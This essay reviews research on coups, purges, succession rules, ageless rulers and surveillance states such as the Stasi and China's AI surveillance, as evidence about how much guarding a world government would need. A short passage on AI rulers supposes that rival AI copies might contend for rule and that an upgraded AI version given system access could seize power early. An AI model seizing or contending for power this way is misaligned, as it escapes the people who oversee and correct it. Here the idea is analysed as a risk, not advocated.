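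*Strategic Logic of Elite Purges in Dictatorships* (Sudduth, 2016) found that dictators purged more when the risk of a coup was lower. Its data cover 438 leaders in 111 countries from 1969 to 2003, with purges in 320 of 3,200 leader-years, or one in ten. Leaders who had taken power in a coup were less likely than other new leaders to fall to one in their first two or so years, presumably because they had just shown that enough armed men supported them. They were also more likely to purge for about their first five years. Other leaders faced more danger at the start and purged least then.

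Sudduth then estimated each leader's risk of a coup in each year and compared it with what was normal for the country. When the risk was unusually low, leaders purged more and targeted higher-ranking officers. This result agrees with the first, though the two tests are not fully independent, since she estimates the risk partly from how a leader came to power and how long ago.

This seems to count against Seth Herd's idea that secure power makes rulers kinder. Dictators used safe moments to get rid of people who might threaten them later, including some who had put them in power.

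But these rulers were safe only for the time being, and Sudduth's explanation depends on that. Suppose officers would have a 10 percent chance of overthrowing the ruler now and a 30 percent chance in a few years. A purge that keeps the later chance at 10 percent helps the ruler, and the officers have no reason to strike now because waiting leaves them no worse off. If the chance were going to stay at 10 percent anyway, the ruler would gain nothing from a purge that officers would tolerate. Sudduth's results show that temporary safety does not bring restraint, but they cannot show what permanent safety would do, because no ruler in the data had it. A world ruler who was safe but unsure of it would probably behave more like Sudduth's dictators than like Herd's contented autocrat.

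Sudduth finds that the more purges a leader has carried out, the more likely they are to carry out another. This may be because each purge creates new enemies, or because some leaders are more suspicious from the start. Her data do not show which explanation is correct.

*Purging Militaries* has a larger dataset, which lists 1,007 purges between 1965 and 2005. It covers 566 leaders, some of whom carried out no purges and most of whom never carried out a violent one. An autocracy's chance of a purge in a given year was about one in four in most regions and 18 percent in Latin America. The figure is higher than Sudduth's partly because the dataset also includes dismissals for incompetence or crime. The yearly chance of a purge was similar across the four decades.

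Two studies suggest that a long-lived ruler could need fewer purges over time. Goldring and Matthews (2021) find that dictators are more likely to purge the first generation of the elite, who are powerful because they bargained for their positions and have ties throughout the regime. Their replacements owe their positions to the ruler. Braithwaite and Sudduth (2016) argue that removing senior officers could also discourage public unrest by showing that the regime can get rid of powerful people. A new ruler, however, would have to start again with new colleagues.

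### Countries that hardly face coups

Some governments spend little on coup-proofing and almost never face a coup. Most of them are rich, democratic or both.

In a 1990 study of 121 countries, the political scientists John Londregan and Keith Poole found that coups were far more common in poor countries, and that one coup made another more likely. They called this the coup trap. Adam Przeworski and Fernando Limongi later found that, between 1950 and 1990, no democracy collapsed in a country richer than Argentina was in 1975. Higher income does not rule out coups, since the army seized power in Thailand, by then a middle-income country, in 2006 and 2014.

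Fewer people try to seize the governments of rich countries than those of poor ones, even though rich countries' governments control far more money. This does not fit the contest model well, in which a richer regime is a bigger prize and so attracts a harder fight. Perhaps officers in rich countries have more to lose, or rich countries have institutions that make a coup unthinkable. If wealth itself protects governments, a singleton that made everyone rich would become safer without extra guards, but wealth alone would not help if the protection comes from institutions.

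In Hamilton College's *De Bruin Book Addresses Hot Topic*, an interview from November 2020, De Bruin stresses that American soldiers have internalised the norm against interfering in politics. She limited her book to countries where such norms are weaker. Such a norm takes little effort to maintain, but it can take generations to form, and nobody knows how to produce one on demand. Her book covers only traditional military coups, not leaders who try to stay in power illegally. A year after the interview, she wrote that Donald Trump's efforts to remain in office had shown her the limits of studying traditional coups separately. A president who refused to leave office might be a bigger danger to a world republic than a general who attempted a coup.

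Autocracies can achieve some of this stability. In Sudduth's data, those with a political party and those with larger military budgets had fewer successful coups. Svolik argues that regular committees with fixed rules also help, because a ruler's allies can see whether he is keeping his promises and are less likely to rebel over a misunderstanding. His main example is China after Deng's reforms, where the leading party bodies began to meet on a schedule. But the arrangement was not permanent. Xi Jinping had the presidential term limit abolished in 2018 and has repeatedly purged the army.

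A more drastic solution is to have no army. José Figueres won Costa Rica's civil war in 1948 and abolished the army that December. The 1949 constitution made the ban permanent. A few months after the abolition, his security minister seized two barracks but gave up within days. No coup has toppled a Costa Rican government since.

Other countries that abolished their armies have done less well. Panama replaced its army with a police force after the American invasion of 1989. In December 1990, a former police chief led some of the force's officers in a revolt, which American troops put down. Haiti's president, Jean-Bertrand Aristide, disbanded the army in 1995. Nine years later, rebels who included former soldiers advanced across the country and he fled. Advocates of abolishing armies usually cite Costa Rica, which makes the policy look safer than it is because Costa Rica is the best case.

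Costa Rica also had powerful allies. When exiles invaded from Nicaragua in 1955, the Organization of American States intervened and the United States sold the government four fighter planes for a dollar each. A singleton would have no allies, but it would also have no neighbour from which exiles could invade. It could probably do without an army more easily than any country can, if its police could handle a revolt. The events in San José and Panama City suggest that it would then need to guard against the police.

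### Making power less worth seizing

A singleton could also try to reduce the number of plotters by making its top office less valuable. In the contest model, halving the prize halves what a ruler needs to spend on guarding. A constitution might give the head of government a short term, few powers and a safe retirement. Regions might keep their own taxes and courts, so someone who captured the capital would gain little.

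Limits on an office make it less tempting to seize only if a usurper cannot quickly remove them. Plotters care about what they could do with the office after seizing it, and the limits may not survive the seizure. In Niger, the limits on the office Tchiani took in 2023 did not bind him. He dissolved the political parties and in 2025 became transitional president, extending military rule until at least 2030.

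Physical limits may therefore work better than legal ones. Someone who seized power in Costa Rica would have no army to command and would need years to build one. Someone who seized control of a singleton with worldwide surveillance and a large police force could control everyone from the first day. Expanding those defenses would make a coup harder but also more rewarding, so a ruler might become safer by dismantling some of them.

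A region with its own police and revenue can resist a usurper, but it can also rebel, as Satsuma and Chōshū did in Japan. Exile abroad has given many defeated leaders a reason to leave quietly, but a singleton could not offer it. Unless it could credibly promise safety at home, rulers and plotters would have more reason to fight to the end.

### Foreign help and very long rule

Foreign states affect many of these figures, and researchers cannot easily isolate their influence. In Benin in December 2025, the presidential guard and regional partners together stopped the coup, according to allAfrica's *How Africa Can Halt the 'New Wave' of Coups* (2025). The Cline Center records whether a foreign government was involved in each coup, but not which one. Even a complete record would miss coups that officers never plotted because they expected a foreign ally to intervene. A singleton would have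 no foreign enemies or foreign rescuers, and the statistics do not show which absence would matter more.

The figures also cover reigns too short to be much evidence about permanence. Fidel Castro ruled Cuba for about half a century, which is exceptionally long for a modern dictator but very short for a regime meant to last forever. Even if no coup had succeeded in Sudduth's 3,200 leader-years, that would have been strong evidence only that the yearly risk was below about 0.1 percent, and a risk near that level is far too high for anything like permanence. It would take about three million years of rule without a successful coup to show in the same way that the yearly risk was below one in a million.

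## Statistics on succession

Even a ruler who defeats every plot eventually dies, and supporters usually start planning for that well in advance. Their plans can endanger the ruler, so succession affects the risk of a coup as well as what happens after the ruler's death.

### The crown-prince problem

The political scientist John Herz described the dilemma in 1952 and called it the crown-prince problem. An official heir gains followers, because anyone who wants a career under the next ruler has reason to please the heir now. The heir also gains a motive for a coup, which would bring power sooner and remove the risk that the ruler picks someone else.

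*Delivering Stability* (Kokkonen and Sundell, 2014) explains why naming nobody is also dangerous. Without an heir, supporters expect a fight when the ruler dies, and they know the winner may jail or kill the losers. Some may prefer to start the fight early, at a time they choose. An ageing ruler with no heir also cannot promise that anyone will reward loyalty after the ruler's death.

In 1987 Gordon Tullock proposed that the heir should be much younger than the ruler. A king of 50 with a son of 25 is fairly safe, because the son can expect to inherit in middle age and has little reason to risk his life in a coup. A brother of 48 may never rule unless he seizes power. If the law automatically makes the eldest son heir, supporters also know whom to rally around.

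How desperately people fight over a succession depends on what happens to the losers. In *The Killing Game*, Egorov and Sonin model a ruler who has just beaten a rival and can execute or spare him. A spared rival will try again, while executing him brings peace until a new challenger appears. But a ruler who has executed rivals is more likely to be killed if he later loses, because the next winner will be too afraid to spare him. So killing can persist because earlier rulers killed. In their 2024 survey, they treat such a pattern as an institution that no ruler designed.

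*Coup Risk and Designated Successors in Autocracies* (Sharman, 2023) describes two centuries in which the Ottoman Empire had no formal rule of succession. When a sultan died, his sons raced to the capital from the provinces they governed, and the losers were murdered. If a singleton's first succession ended in executions, later rulers might find it hard to stop the practice, because the first to spare a rival would face immediate danger in exchange for better odds of surviving a later defeat.

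### European monarchs from 1000 to 1800

Kokkonen and Sundell tested Tullock's idea on 961 monarchs in 42 European states. Under primogeniture, the eldest son inherited. In elective monarchies, leading nobles chose the ruler, usually from the royal family. Under agnatic seniority, the ruler's eldest brother came before any of his sons. The researchers counted monarchs as deposed if domestic opponents murdered them or forced them to abdicate, or if they died in a civil war.

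| Succession rule | Monarchs | Deposed | Average reign (years) | Average age gap to successor (years) | Rough yearly risk of deposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primogeniture | 451 | 16% | 21.6 | 22.3 | 0.7% |
| Election | 386 | 49% | 12.4 | 15.3 | 4.0% |
| Agnatic seniority | 124 | 57% | 9.1 | 9.6 | 6.3% |

The last column divides the share deposed by the average reign. These raw figures overstate the effect of primogeniture, because it spread during the same centuries that the murder of monarchs became rarer. The researchers therefore controlled for trends over time, parliaments, religion, foreign threats and the age of the state. The risk of deposition was still a little over 60 percent lower for monarchs under primogeniture than for elected monarchs.

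Perhaps only kings who were already strong could impose primogeniture. To reduce this problem, Kokkonen and Sundell also compared succession rules within the twelve states that changed theirs. Compared with election, the risk was 66 percent lower under primogeniture and about 2.6 times as high under agnatic seniority, so having an heir of the wrong age seems to have been worse than having none.

This comparison cannot exclude that a state changed its rule just when its kings were growing stronger. The researchers also counted a new law only if at least one succession had followed it and the new monarch had survived the first year. That leaves out reforms that failed at once, so it may make the surviving rules look safer than they were.

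The evidence on age is weaker. Monarchs succeeded by their brothers were about four times as likely to have been deposed as those succeeded by their sons. This fits Tullock's argument, but people who overthrow a king have good reason not to crown his son, so the overthrow may explain why a brother succeeded.

Succession could also start a war after a peaceful death. Opalo's *Leadership Succession and the Risk of Civil War in Autocratic Europe* (2020) reproduces the findings of a later study by Kokkonen and Sundell of 28 states over 800 years. The study concentrates on monarchs who died naturally, because unrest is less likely to have caused those deaths. It found that successions substantially raised the risk of civil war, and that such wars declined drastically when hereditary monarchies replaced elective ones.

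Primogeniture would suit a singleton better than it suited medieval kingdoms, because a singleton could have a child ruler without risking invasion. The main drawback of primogeniture was that it could give the throne to a child or a fool. Broadstreet's *How Medieval and Early Modern Monarchies Cheated Death* points out that election and inheritance by brothers more often produced adults who were ready for battle. States with primogeniture were at first more likely to lose their monarchs to foreign enemies, and became less likely to do so only after two or three centuries.

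But war also helped to spread primogeniture. All eleven states that used only election or agnatic seniority lost their independence, nine of them by conquest. Of the nineteen that always used primogeniture, ten survived and only one fell to conquest. A singleton with a bad succession rule would have no better-organised neighbour to copy or fear, so it might keep that rule until an internal crisis ended it.

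A law of succession is a good example of a safeguard on which effort can level off, because it takes little effort to maintain and the European kings who benefited from primogeniture did not have to keep making it stricter. Primogeniture still left a risk of deposition of about 0.7 percent a year, which gives a line of monarchs an even chance of a deposition in a little under a century.

### Naming a successor in modern dictatorships

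Hereditary successions were extremely rare in dictatorships between 1946 and 2015, according to *Autocratic Constitutions and Leadership Succession in Dictatorial Regimes*, a paper that the political scientist Anne Meng presented at the New Economic School in Moscow. Most rulers who want an orderly succession have to rely on a written rule or a political party.

Frantz and Stein (2017), in *Countering Coups*, find that dictators with established succession rules face fewer coup attempts. They argue that some ambitious insiders have more to gain by waiting their turn, so plotters have a harder time finding partners. Because dictators might adopt such rules in response to their coup risk, Frantz and Stein also used instrumental variables, a technique that tries to isolate differences in rules that arose for unrelated reasons.

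*Winning the Game of Thrones* (Meng 2021) finds that African autocracies were more likely to have peaceful transitions if the constitution named the vice president as successor. Vice presidents have resources of their own, which discourages other factions from challenging them. Naming someone without a power base did not help. However, an heir strong enough to take over smoothly could also seize power early. Defenders of naming a strong heir reply that the heir usually does best by waiting, and that other plotters would have to defeat both the ruler and the heir.

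Sharman suspects that rulers name successors once they are already safe from coups. Sharman used machine learning to estimate the risk of a coup in 2,400 country-years across 103 countries, and found that autocracies with a higher risk were less likely to have a vice president. If Sharman is right, countries with named successors would have fewer coups even if naming a successor prevented none. Frantz and Stein's technique addresses this problem, but only if the reasons it relies on are unrelated to coups.

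When a ruler names an heir, the other contenders also learn that they have lost. In November 2017, Zimbabwe's 93-year-old president, Robert Mugabe, dismissed his vice president, which cleared the way for his wife to succeed him. About a week later the army took over the capital, and the man he had dismissed became president.

Mexican presidents managed this danger with secrecy. Near the end of his single six-year term, a president would choose his successor from the cabinet, but for as long as he could he made it look as if three or four ministers were in the running. Once he announced his choice, the party united behind the successor before the losers could organise. Sharman counts eleven peaceful transfers under this system between 1934 and 2000. A ruler for life would find this system harder to copy, since ministers would have to stay hopeful for decades instead of a few years.

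Egorov and Sonin consider an institutionalised ruling party the solution to the succession problem, and cite Mexico's party and the Chinese Communist Party from 1976 to 2019. In Meng's global data, however, having a party did not strongly predict a peaceful succession, which suggests that a party alone is not enough. The Mexican and Chinese parties could replace a leader, but Guinea's ruling party depended on President Sékou Touré. It had filled the national assembly for decades when he died in 1984. The army seized power about a week later and dissolved the party.

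Even a smooth succession can lead a new ruler to guard more heavily against insiders for a time. In *Authoritarian Survival and Leadership Succession in North Korea and Beyond*, Goldring and Ward (2025) argue that personalist rulers help their heirs by building up a group of supporters from outside the rulers' inner circle. Once in office, the heir relies on this group to help push aside the predecessor's allies, and later turns on some of the group too. Kim Jong Un inherited power in North Korea in December 2011 and had his powerful uncle executed two years later. This kind of guarding would rise and fall with each change of ruler, but wouldn't necessarily grow from one reign to the next.

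### When a dictator dies in office

Kendall-Taylor and Frantz (2016) conclude in *When Dictators Die* that regimes usually survive a dictator's death, although outsiders often expect them to change. Their summary for Good Authority, *What happens when ailing dictators die?* (2016), covers all 79 autocrats who died of natural causes in office between 1946 and 2012. The regime was still intact the following year in 87 percent of cases and after five years in 76 percent. When leaders left in other ways, such as coups, revolts or term limits, the figures were 43 and 32 percent.

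That comparison makes deaths in office look safer for regimes than they are, because people who stage a revolt often want to remove the whole regime. An ordinary year is a better benchmark. The data that Geddes, Wright and Frantz collected imply that no more than about 6 percent of autocratic regimes collapse each year, which would leave at least 73 percent in place after five years. Regimes that lost a leader to natural causes were therefore about as likely to survive five years as regimes in general.

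However, about 13 percent of these regimes fell by the following year, at least twice the ordinary rate, while only about 3 percent a year fell over the next four years. A ruler's death seems to bring a short period of danger and then a fairly calm one, although the 13 percent figure rests on only about ten collapses. A brief rise in risk would also fit the civil wars that followed royal deaths in Europe.

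Leaders who die in office are unusual. They had ruled for 16 years on average, compared with seven for leaders who left in other ways, so most had already outlasted their enemies. The people around these leaders had chosen to support them and had privileges to protect. Institutions also mattered. When the leader died, 22 percent of highly personal dictatorships collapsed, compared with 6 percent of dictatorships with a strong party or other established institutions.

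### If rulers did not age

Anders Sandberg, then a researcher at Oxford, estimated how much longer dictators would rule if they never grew old. He described the work in the interview *Oxford's Anders Sandberg on solar flares, the annual risk of nuclear war* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018). Using databases of political leaders, he modelled how age affects the chance of losing power and removed that effect. Authoritarian leaders ruled for about 12 years on average, and without ageing they would have ruled for about four more. Most lost power to the people around them before they were too old to hold on to it.

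Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) cites this result as forthcoming, and no published version seems to have appeared. Without one, other researchers cannot check which leaders Sandberg counted or how uncertain the estimate is.

An average can also obscure the cases that matter most for a singleton. The average gain would be four years if every dictator ruled four years longer, or if one in a hundred ruled 400 years longer and the rest gained nothing. How much ageing shortens reigns depends on how likely rulers are to lose power for other reasons. For illustration, the table below assumes that ageing ends any reign that lasts 30 years.

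| Yearly risk from everything except ageing | Average reign with ageing (years) | Average reign without ageing (years) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.6 | 10 |
| 5% | 16 | 20 |
| 1% | 26 | 100 |
| 0.1% | 30 | 1,000 |

At a risk of 5 percent, ending ageing adds about four years, as in Sandberg's estimate. At 0.1 percent, it adds nearly a thousand years. Some real dictators are closer to the lower rows of the table. In Meduza's *A very grim portrait* (2023), a researcher says that after 20 years in office, personalist leaders are more likely to die in power than to leave in any other way. Nyrup finds in *The Case Against Eternal Life* that the average age of dictators has risen from 55 to 65 since 1950, partly because they live longer and partly because they have become better at staying in power.

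These calculations assume that the other dangers would stay the same, but people would behave differently under an ageless ruler. Tullock's young heir is patient because the king will die. If the king never aged, the heir would gain nothing by waiting. Every ambitious subordinate would be in the position of the king's brother, and coups might become more common. But Smith (2023) discusses a theory that signs of failing health increase the danger of coups and revolts. An ageless ruler would show no such signs and could promise to reward supporters indefinitely. Nobody has data on which effect would be larger.

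Wiblin and Harris report that Caplan gives an ageless Stalin an 80 percent chance of still ruling Russia in 2018, 65 years after his actual death. That implies about a 0.3 percent risk of losing power each year, less than half the rate for European monarchs under primogeniture. Stalin was far more secure than most dictators, so Sandberg's average does not refute Caplan's estimate, but the estimate requires extraordinary security for all that time.

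Caplan argues that successions are the main source of changes in a regime's policy. The Soviet regime outlived Stalin by 38 years, and the Chinese Communist Party still rules China half a century after Mao. Both deaths would count as successful transitions in a tally of surviving regimes, even though Khrushchev and Deng abandoned much of what their predecessors had built. Caplan's argument is therefore compatible with Sandberg's estimate that ageing shortens the average reign by only a few years.

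A longer average reign would slow these changes only a little. If each new leader had a 10 percent chance of abandoning the founder's goals, the goals would have about a 42 percent chance of lasting a century with 12-year reigns and about a 52 percent chance with 16-year reigns. A founder who wanted the goals to last would gain much more from a reliable way of choosing successors than from adding four years to the average reign.

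### Which singletons would have a succession problem

A human world dictator would face the full problem of succession. Ending ageing would postpone it, but the ruler would still need a succession plan because they could die in an accident.

A ruling committee replaces its members one at a time, so no single heir stands to gain everything from one death. Its weak point is the power to fill vacancies. A faction that controlled appointments could gradually take over without breaking any rule, and an unexpected death could upset the balance between members even under fair rules.

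An electorate has no designated heir, since nobody knows who will win the next election. Losers can also try again in a few years, which gives them less reason to attempt a coup. But Forethought lists the replacement of old generations of voters by new ones as a source of continual change in democracies. That change is a threat only if the singleton exists to preserve particular values, since changing views are part of how a singleton that exists to preserve the vote should work.

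An AI ruler need not age, and Forethought notes that copies stored in many places would protect it from accidents and assassination. The copies would gain nothing by overthrowing one another if they shared a goal and did not care which of them ruled. But if each wanted to rule, they would be more dangerous rivals than a king's brothers, because they would all be equally able and none would have to hurry.

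Upgrading the ruler would bring back the crown-prince problem. Before a more capable version took over, somebody would have to test it and give it access to important systems, which might leave it better placed to seize power early than any vice president. The ruler could avoid this by never upgrading, much as Caplan's world state could safely stagnate, but its subjects might still build better systems.

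## Observation of surveillance states

A government can watch its population every day, whereas coups and successions happen only in particular years. Police states keep payrolls, budgets and files, so researchers can check whether surveillance grew once it was in place, and sometimes why. All of these states had foreign rivals, which probably led some of them to watch their people more closely than a singleton would need to.

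### How the Stasi grew

The Ministry for State Security, known as the Stasi, was East Germany's secret police from 1950 until the regime collapsed. It failed to foresee the strikes and demonstrations that spread across the country in June 1953, and it grew substantially afterwards.

That expansion followed a threat, but most of the later growth came in calmer times. *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, 2019) describes most of the 1960s and 1970s as relatively stable. The Berlin Wall had closed the last easy escape route in 1961, and people were trying to make the best of the system. Yet the Stasi's full-time staff grew from about 45,000 in the early 1970s to over 80,000 a decade later, while the population shrank slightly. *Anatomie der Staatssicherheit*, the official handbook of the Stasi Records Archive (Stasi-Unterlagen-Archiv), puts the final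 number at about 91,000.

The Stasi also ran a network of unofficial informers, who kept their ordinary jobs and secretly reported on friends, neighbours and colleagues. Complete national records survive only for the last few years, but figures from the district of Frankfurt an der Oder give an idea of the trend. The district had 533 informers in 1952, 2,986 in 1965 and a peak of 4,977 in 1985. The number grew more than fivefold in the first thirteen years, but by only two thirds in the next twenty.

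In the 1980s, East Germany's Stasi had about 142,000 informers and 85,000 regular staff, together more than 1.3 percent of the population. Lichter and colleagues report that the density of informers was stable during that decade. Opposition was growing, so the Stasi's size did not closely follow unrest in either period. Because East Germany was short of money and workers by then, the levelling off is weak evidence that its leaders felt safe.

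Contact with West Germany probably explains some of the Stasi's growth in the 1970s. As relations between the two German states improved, many more Westerners visited, and the Stasi regarded these contacts as dangerous. A singleton would have no neighbouring state to prompt such growth.

Other causes were internal. Each Stasi district office decided for itself how to secure its territory. The district of Karl-Marx-Stadt had 11 percent of East Germany's population but about a third of the people under constant observation. Magdeburg had 8 percent of the population but 17 percent of the tapped telephone conversations. Historians attribute such differences partly to the strength of local opposition and the presence of important industries, and partly to how zealous the officers in charge were.

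The ruling party was in a poor position to restrain the Stasi. According to the Stasi-Unterlagen-Archiv handbook, the party leadership supervised the Stasi's staffing less and less. In 1986 it cut the number of senior Stasi posts that its security department had to approve from 94 to 37. The party relied on this department to watch its guards, as in Hobbes's regress, but the department's officials who dealt with the Stasi were themselves Stasi officers.

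The Stasi was near its peak size in the autumn of 1989. On 9 October, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig while thousands of police and soldiers stood by. By early December, protesters were occupying Stasi offices around the country. The regime had plenty of information about its opponents but was no longer willing to use force on that many people.

### Costs outside the security budget

Most of what East Germany lost by using informers did not appear in any security budget. Berlin set almost every other policy for the whole country, but the Stasi's district offices chose their own methods. Neighbouring counties on opposite sides of a district border were therefore probably similar in most ways except how heavily the Stasi spied on them. To estimate the losses, Lichter and colleagues compared people who had lived in such counties just before the Wall fell, using a survey that followed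 them for years after reunification.

The share of informers in a county ranged from 0.12 to 1.03 percent. A typical difference between counties (one standard deviation) was about 14 informers per 10,000 people. An increase of that size reduced people's trust in strangers by a tenth of a standard deviation, lowered individual income by 84 euros a month, and raised the share of time people spent unemployed by 1.4 percentage points. Where there were more informers, people were also less likely to start their own businesses and less interested in politics. Lower levels of education seem to explain much of the economic damage.

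As a rough calculation, if 5,000 of 10,000 residents each lost 84 euros a month, the total loss would be 420,000 euros a month, or 30,000 euros for each extra informer. Even a tenth of that would be far more than the Stasi spent on a typical informer. The estimate covers everything that came with heavier spying, including arrests and blocked careers, so the informers' reports alone may have done less harm.

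With no rivals to fall behind, a singleton would have less reason than East Germany had to avoid such losses.

Digital surveillance may damage trust between people less than in-person surveillance does. *The Social Costs of Digital vs. In-Person Surveillance* (Xu 2020) reports a survey experiment with over 500 students at two Chinese universities. The results supported the idea that both kinds discourage people from taking part in civic life, but that digital surveillance is less likely to make them distrust one another. Being watched by a camera gives people no reason to suspect that a friend is lying to them. However, students living under surveillance may be careful about what they write in a questionnaire about it, and the experiment could not measure effects that take decades to appear.

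### Budgets in China and guards elsewhere

Measured by spending, total guarding in China grew between 2007 and 2022, but the guarding share did not. The government spent about 350 billion yuan on what its accounts call public security in 2007 and about 1.4 trillion in 2022, a fourfold increase before adjusting for inflation. The rest of the budget grew faster, so public security's share of it fell from about 7 percent to about 5.5 percent. As a share of the whole economy, it was a little over 1 percent in both years.

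Observers had been alarmed that China was spending more on domestic security than on its armed forces. In a 2017 article covering 1992 to 2012, the political scientist Sheena Chestnut Greitens argued that the rise in domestic security spending looked much less dramatic when compared with the growth of total government spending.

These figures are only a rough measure of guarding. They include ordinary policing and courts, which any government needs, and leave out the censors whom internet companies employ. They also don't measure how much surveillance the money buys. *Xi Jinping's Surveillance State*, by Deng, Demes and Chen, describes how surveillance intensified markedly after Xi came to power in late 2012, using digital tools alongside grassroots organisations. Surveillance could therefore become much more intense without taking up more of the budget, presumably because cameras and computing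 became cheaper.

In a 2006 article, the economists Samuel Bowles and Arjun Jayadev used a much broader measure, which they called guard labour. It covers people whose work is to enforce rules and protect property, such as police officers, soldiers, prison guards, private security staff and workplace supervisors. In the United States, guard labour's share of the workforce had risen considerably since 1890, while the country became far richer. Across countries, the share was higher where incomes were more unequal and governments had less political legitimacy.

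Most guard labour doesn't protect a ruler. A supermarket supervisor who checks on cashiers has little to do with preventing a coup, so the American trend is poor evidence about the security of regimes. The comparison between countries is more useful, and suggests that a singleton with less inequality and wider consent might need fewer guards at the same level of wealth. But causation could also run the other way, if governments that rely heavily on guards become unpopular and can leave their people poor without losing power.

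### What unrest does to purchases

In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) tested whether unrest leads Chinese officials to buy facial-recognition AI, and whether buying it helps them. They collected news reports of 9,267 protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020, and about 28,000 contracts between security agencies and firms that make facial-recognition software. They then looked at how purchases in each prefecture, the level of government below the province, changed after unrest there.

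When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation, purchases in the next quarter rose by about 0.2 standard deviations. Purchases had risen only slightly before the unrest, and the effect faded in later quarters, so officials seem to have been responding to the unrest.

Something else, such as an economic shock, could still have caused both. The researchers also looked only at unrest predictable from local weather on days when there was unrest elsewhere in China. A thunderstorm can affect whether people protest but has no obvious effect on an agency's plans to buy software. This method gave a larger estimate, about 0.38. The exact size is uncertain because the calculation involves randomly dividing the data. Across 100 different divisions, the middle estimate was 0.24.

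Security agencies also bought more high-resolution cameras after unrest. Agencies that had acquired more facial-recognition AI later hired fewer police officers, and a larger share of their new hires went into skilled desk jobs. Total effort therefore increased less than the number of cameras did.

The technology seems to have reduced unrest. Weather that usually made unrest more likely had less effect in prefectures whose security agencies already owned more AI. AI bought by banks, hospitals and schools made no such difference, so the result probably isn't just due to those prefectures being richer or more modern. Beraja and colleagues don't think AI is the main reason for China's political stability.

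These results suggest two opposing feedback loops. If unrest leads to purchases and purchases reduce unrest, buying should eventually slow. But contracts also help the industry. Two years after winning its first contract from a security agency in a prefecture with recent unrest, a firm had produced about 49 percent more software than it otherwise would have, including products for commercial customers. It was also about three times as likely to start exporting. Better products give officials a reason to buy more even when nobody is protesting. The researchers did not measure which loop is stronger, but the number of security contracts rose steadily after 2013.

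Surveillance can also build up because nobody removes it. A prefecture that buys cameras after each protest and keeps them all will have more every year, even if protests don't become more common. Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues (2026), in *AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence*, point out that a facial-recognition network is hard to remove once a government has connected it to national identity databases. This remains true even if the government that bought it loses power.

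They also report that recorded dissent in China kept rising as digital control deepened, mostly over matters such as unpaid wages, seized land and pollution. This rise is consistent with Beraja's results, because dissent might have risen even more without the technology. It also shows that people still have grievances however closely the state watches them. Most of these protests are about local problems and pose no direct threat to the national leadership, so a ruler who cared only about staying in power could tolerate many of them.

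### Surveillance instead of payments

A ruler who doesn't know which citizens are dangerous can try to keep all of them content, for example by spending more on schools and welfare. If surveillance identifies the dangerous ones, the ruler can arrest them and give everyone else less. Xu (2021) made this argument in *To Repress or to Co-opt?* and tested it by comparing Chinese counties that received digital surveillance systems at different times. After the systems arrived, security spending and arrests of political activists increased, while the provision of public goods declined.

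If Xu is right, some of the growth in surveillance replaced payments that were also a form of guarding, so the total amount of guarding may have stayed the same or fallen. A ruler might regard this as a saving, but most citizens would be worse off, including those who had never thought of rebelling. Surveillance budgets alone would therefore overstate the growth of guarding, and would not show why people's lives had become worse.

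### The calibration dilemma

*The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) makes the strongest case that better surveillance will not let a ruler relax. Systems that try to predict who will cause trouble give each person a risk score, and officials choose the score above which they will act. If they set this threshold low, they catch more real opponents but also harass more innocent people, some of whom become opponents as a result, and if they raise it to avoid this, they miss more real threats. The paper calls this the autocrat's calibration dilemma.

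The problem is worse because real threats are rare. Suppose a system scans a million people, ten of whom are dangerous, and correctly classifies 99 percent of both the dangerous and the innocent. It will probably catch all ten, but it will also flag about ten thousand of the 999,990 innocent people. Only about one in a thousand of the people it flags will be dangerous. The police can ignore the alarms, which makes the system useless, or investigate thousands of people who have done nothing.

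Anastasopoulos and Lian write that no amount of processing power can change this arithmetic. That is true if accuracy stays fixed, but the result changes quickly if accuracy improves.

| Accuracy for both groups | Innocent people flagged | Chance that a flagged person is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 10,000 | 0.1% |
| 99.9% | 1,000 | 1% |
| 99.99% | 100 | 9% |
| 99.9999% | 1 | 91% |

Extra checks can have the same effect. Retesting everyone flagged with a second test that is 99 percent accurate would clear all but about 100 of the innocent people, and a third would clear all but one. The three tests together would still catch about 97 percent of the real threats. This works only if the tests make unrelated mistakes. Three programs that all rely on the same phone records would probably be wrong about the same people.

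This kind of accuracy may be impossible for some threats, however good the technology is. Many of the people who marched in Leipzig would have seemed harmless a month earlier, and might honestly have said they had no plans to protest. They joined because others did. No scan of their phones or even their brains in the summer could have found a decision they had not yet made. A ruler could still respond quickly when a crowd began to form, but this requires force as well as prediction.

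China's health codes during the COVID-19 pandemic illustrate the dilemma. An app gave each person a green, yellow or red code, which determined whether they could travel or enter public places. It sent some people into quarantine by mistake, with no clear explanation or workable appeal. In 2022, officials in Henan province reportedly turned bank customers' codes red to stop them from travelling to a protest about their frozen savings. Protests against the lockdowns spread across the country that November, and on 7 December the government abruptly lifted most of its controls. The police then pursued some of the protesters. Anastasopoulos and Lian call such cycles of tightening and sudden loosening "threshold whiplash". The controls were meant to stop a virus, so the case is only indirect evidence about systems used to find political opponents.

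### Why the systems need constant retraining

People change their behaviour when they know what a surveillance system looks for. They invent code words, leave their phones at home or move from public posts to private chats. A model trained on their earlier behaviour then makes more mistakes, and the authorities have to retrain it on new data. People adapt again once they work out what has changed. Anastasopoulos and Lian expect this cycle to continue as long as the surveillance does.

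Survey evidence from China fits part of this account. Chen and Zhan (2025), in *Does Digital Surveillance Boost Citizen Compliance?*, studied two pilot surveillance projects that happened to start around the time of two national surveys. People became considerably more compliant when the surveillance was new, but the effect faded as they got used to it and reassessed the risk of disobeying. Reinforcing the surveillance did not restore the initial effect. Officials who notice this have less reason to add more of the same surveillance, although they might look for a new kind.

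The more a regime represses people, the more they hide what they think, which can also leave its AI with less to learn from. Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023) reproduces the summary of a paper whose author calls this the "Digital Dictator's Dilemma". An experiment with Chinese censorship data found that AI censors were less accurate where there had been more censorship and repression. Accuracy fell further during crises, when people revealed their real opinions, and more data did not easily fix the problem. A censor in one country can learn from what people write freely in others, but a singleton that repressed the whole world would have no such examples.

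Officials also distort the data. Local officials have an incentive to hide incidents when their superiors want stability, and can report more threats than there are when their superiors want vigilance. Companies that sell surveillance systems may exaggerate how well their products work. A risk score based on such reports can be wrong even if it looks precise.

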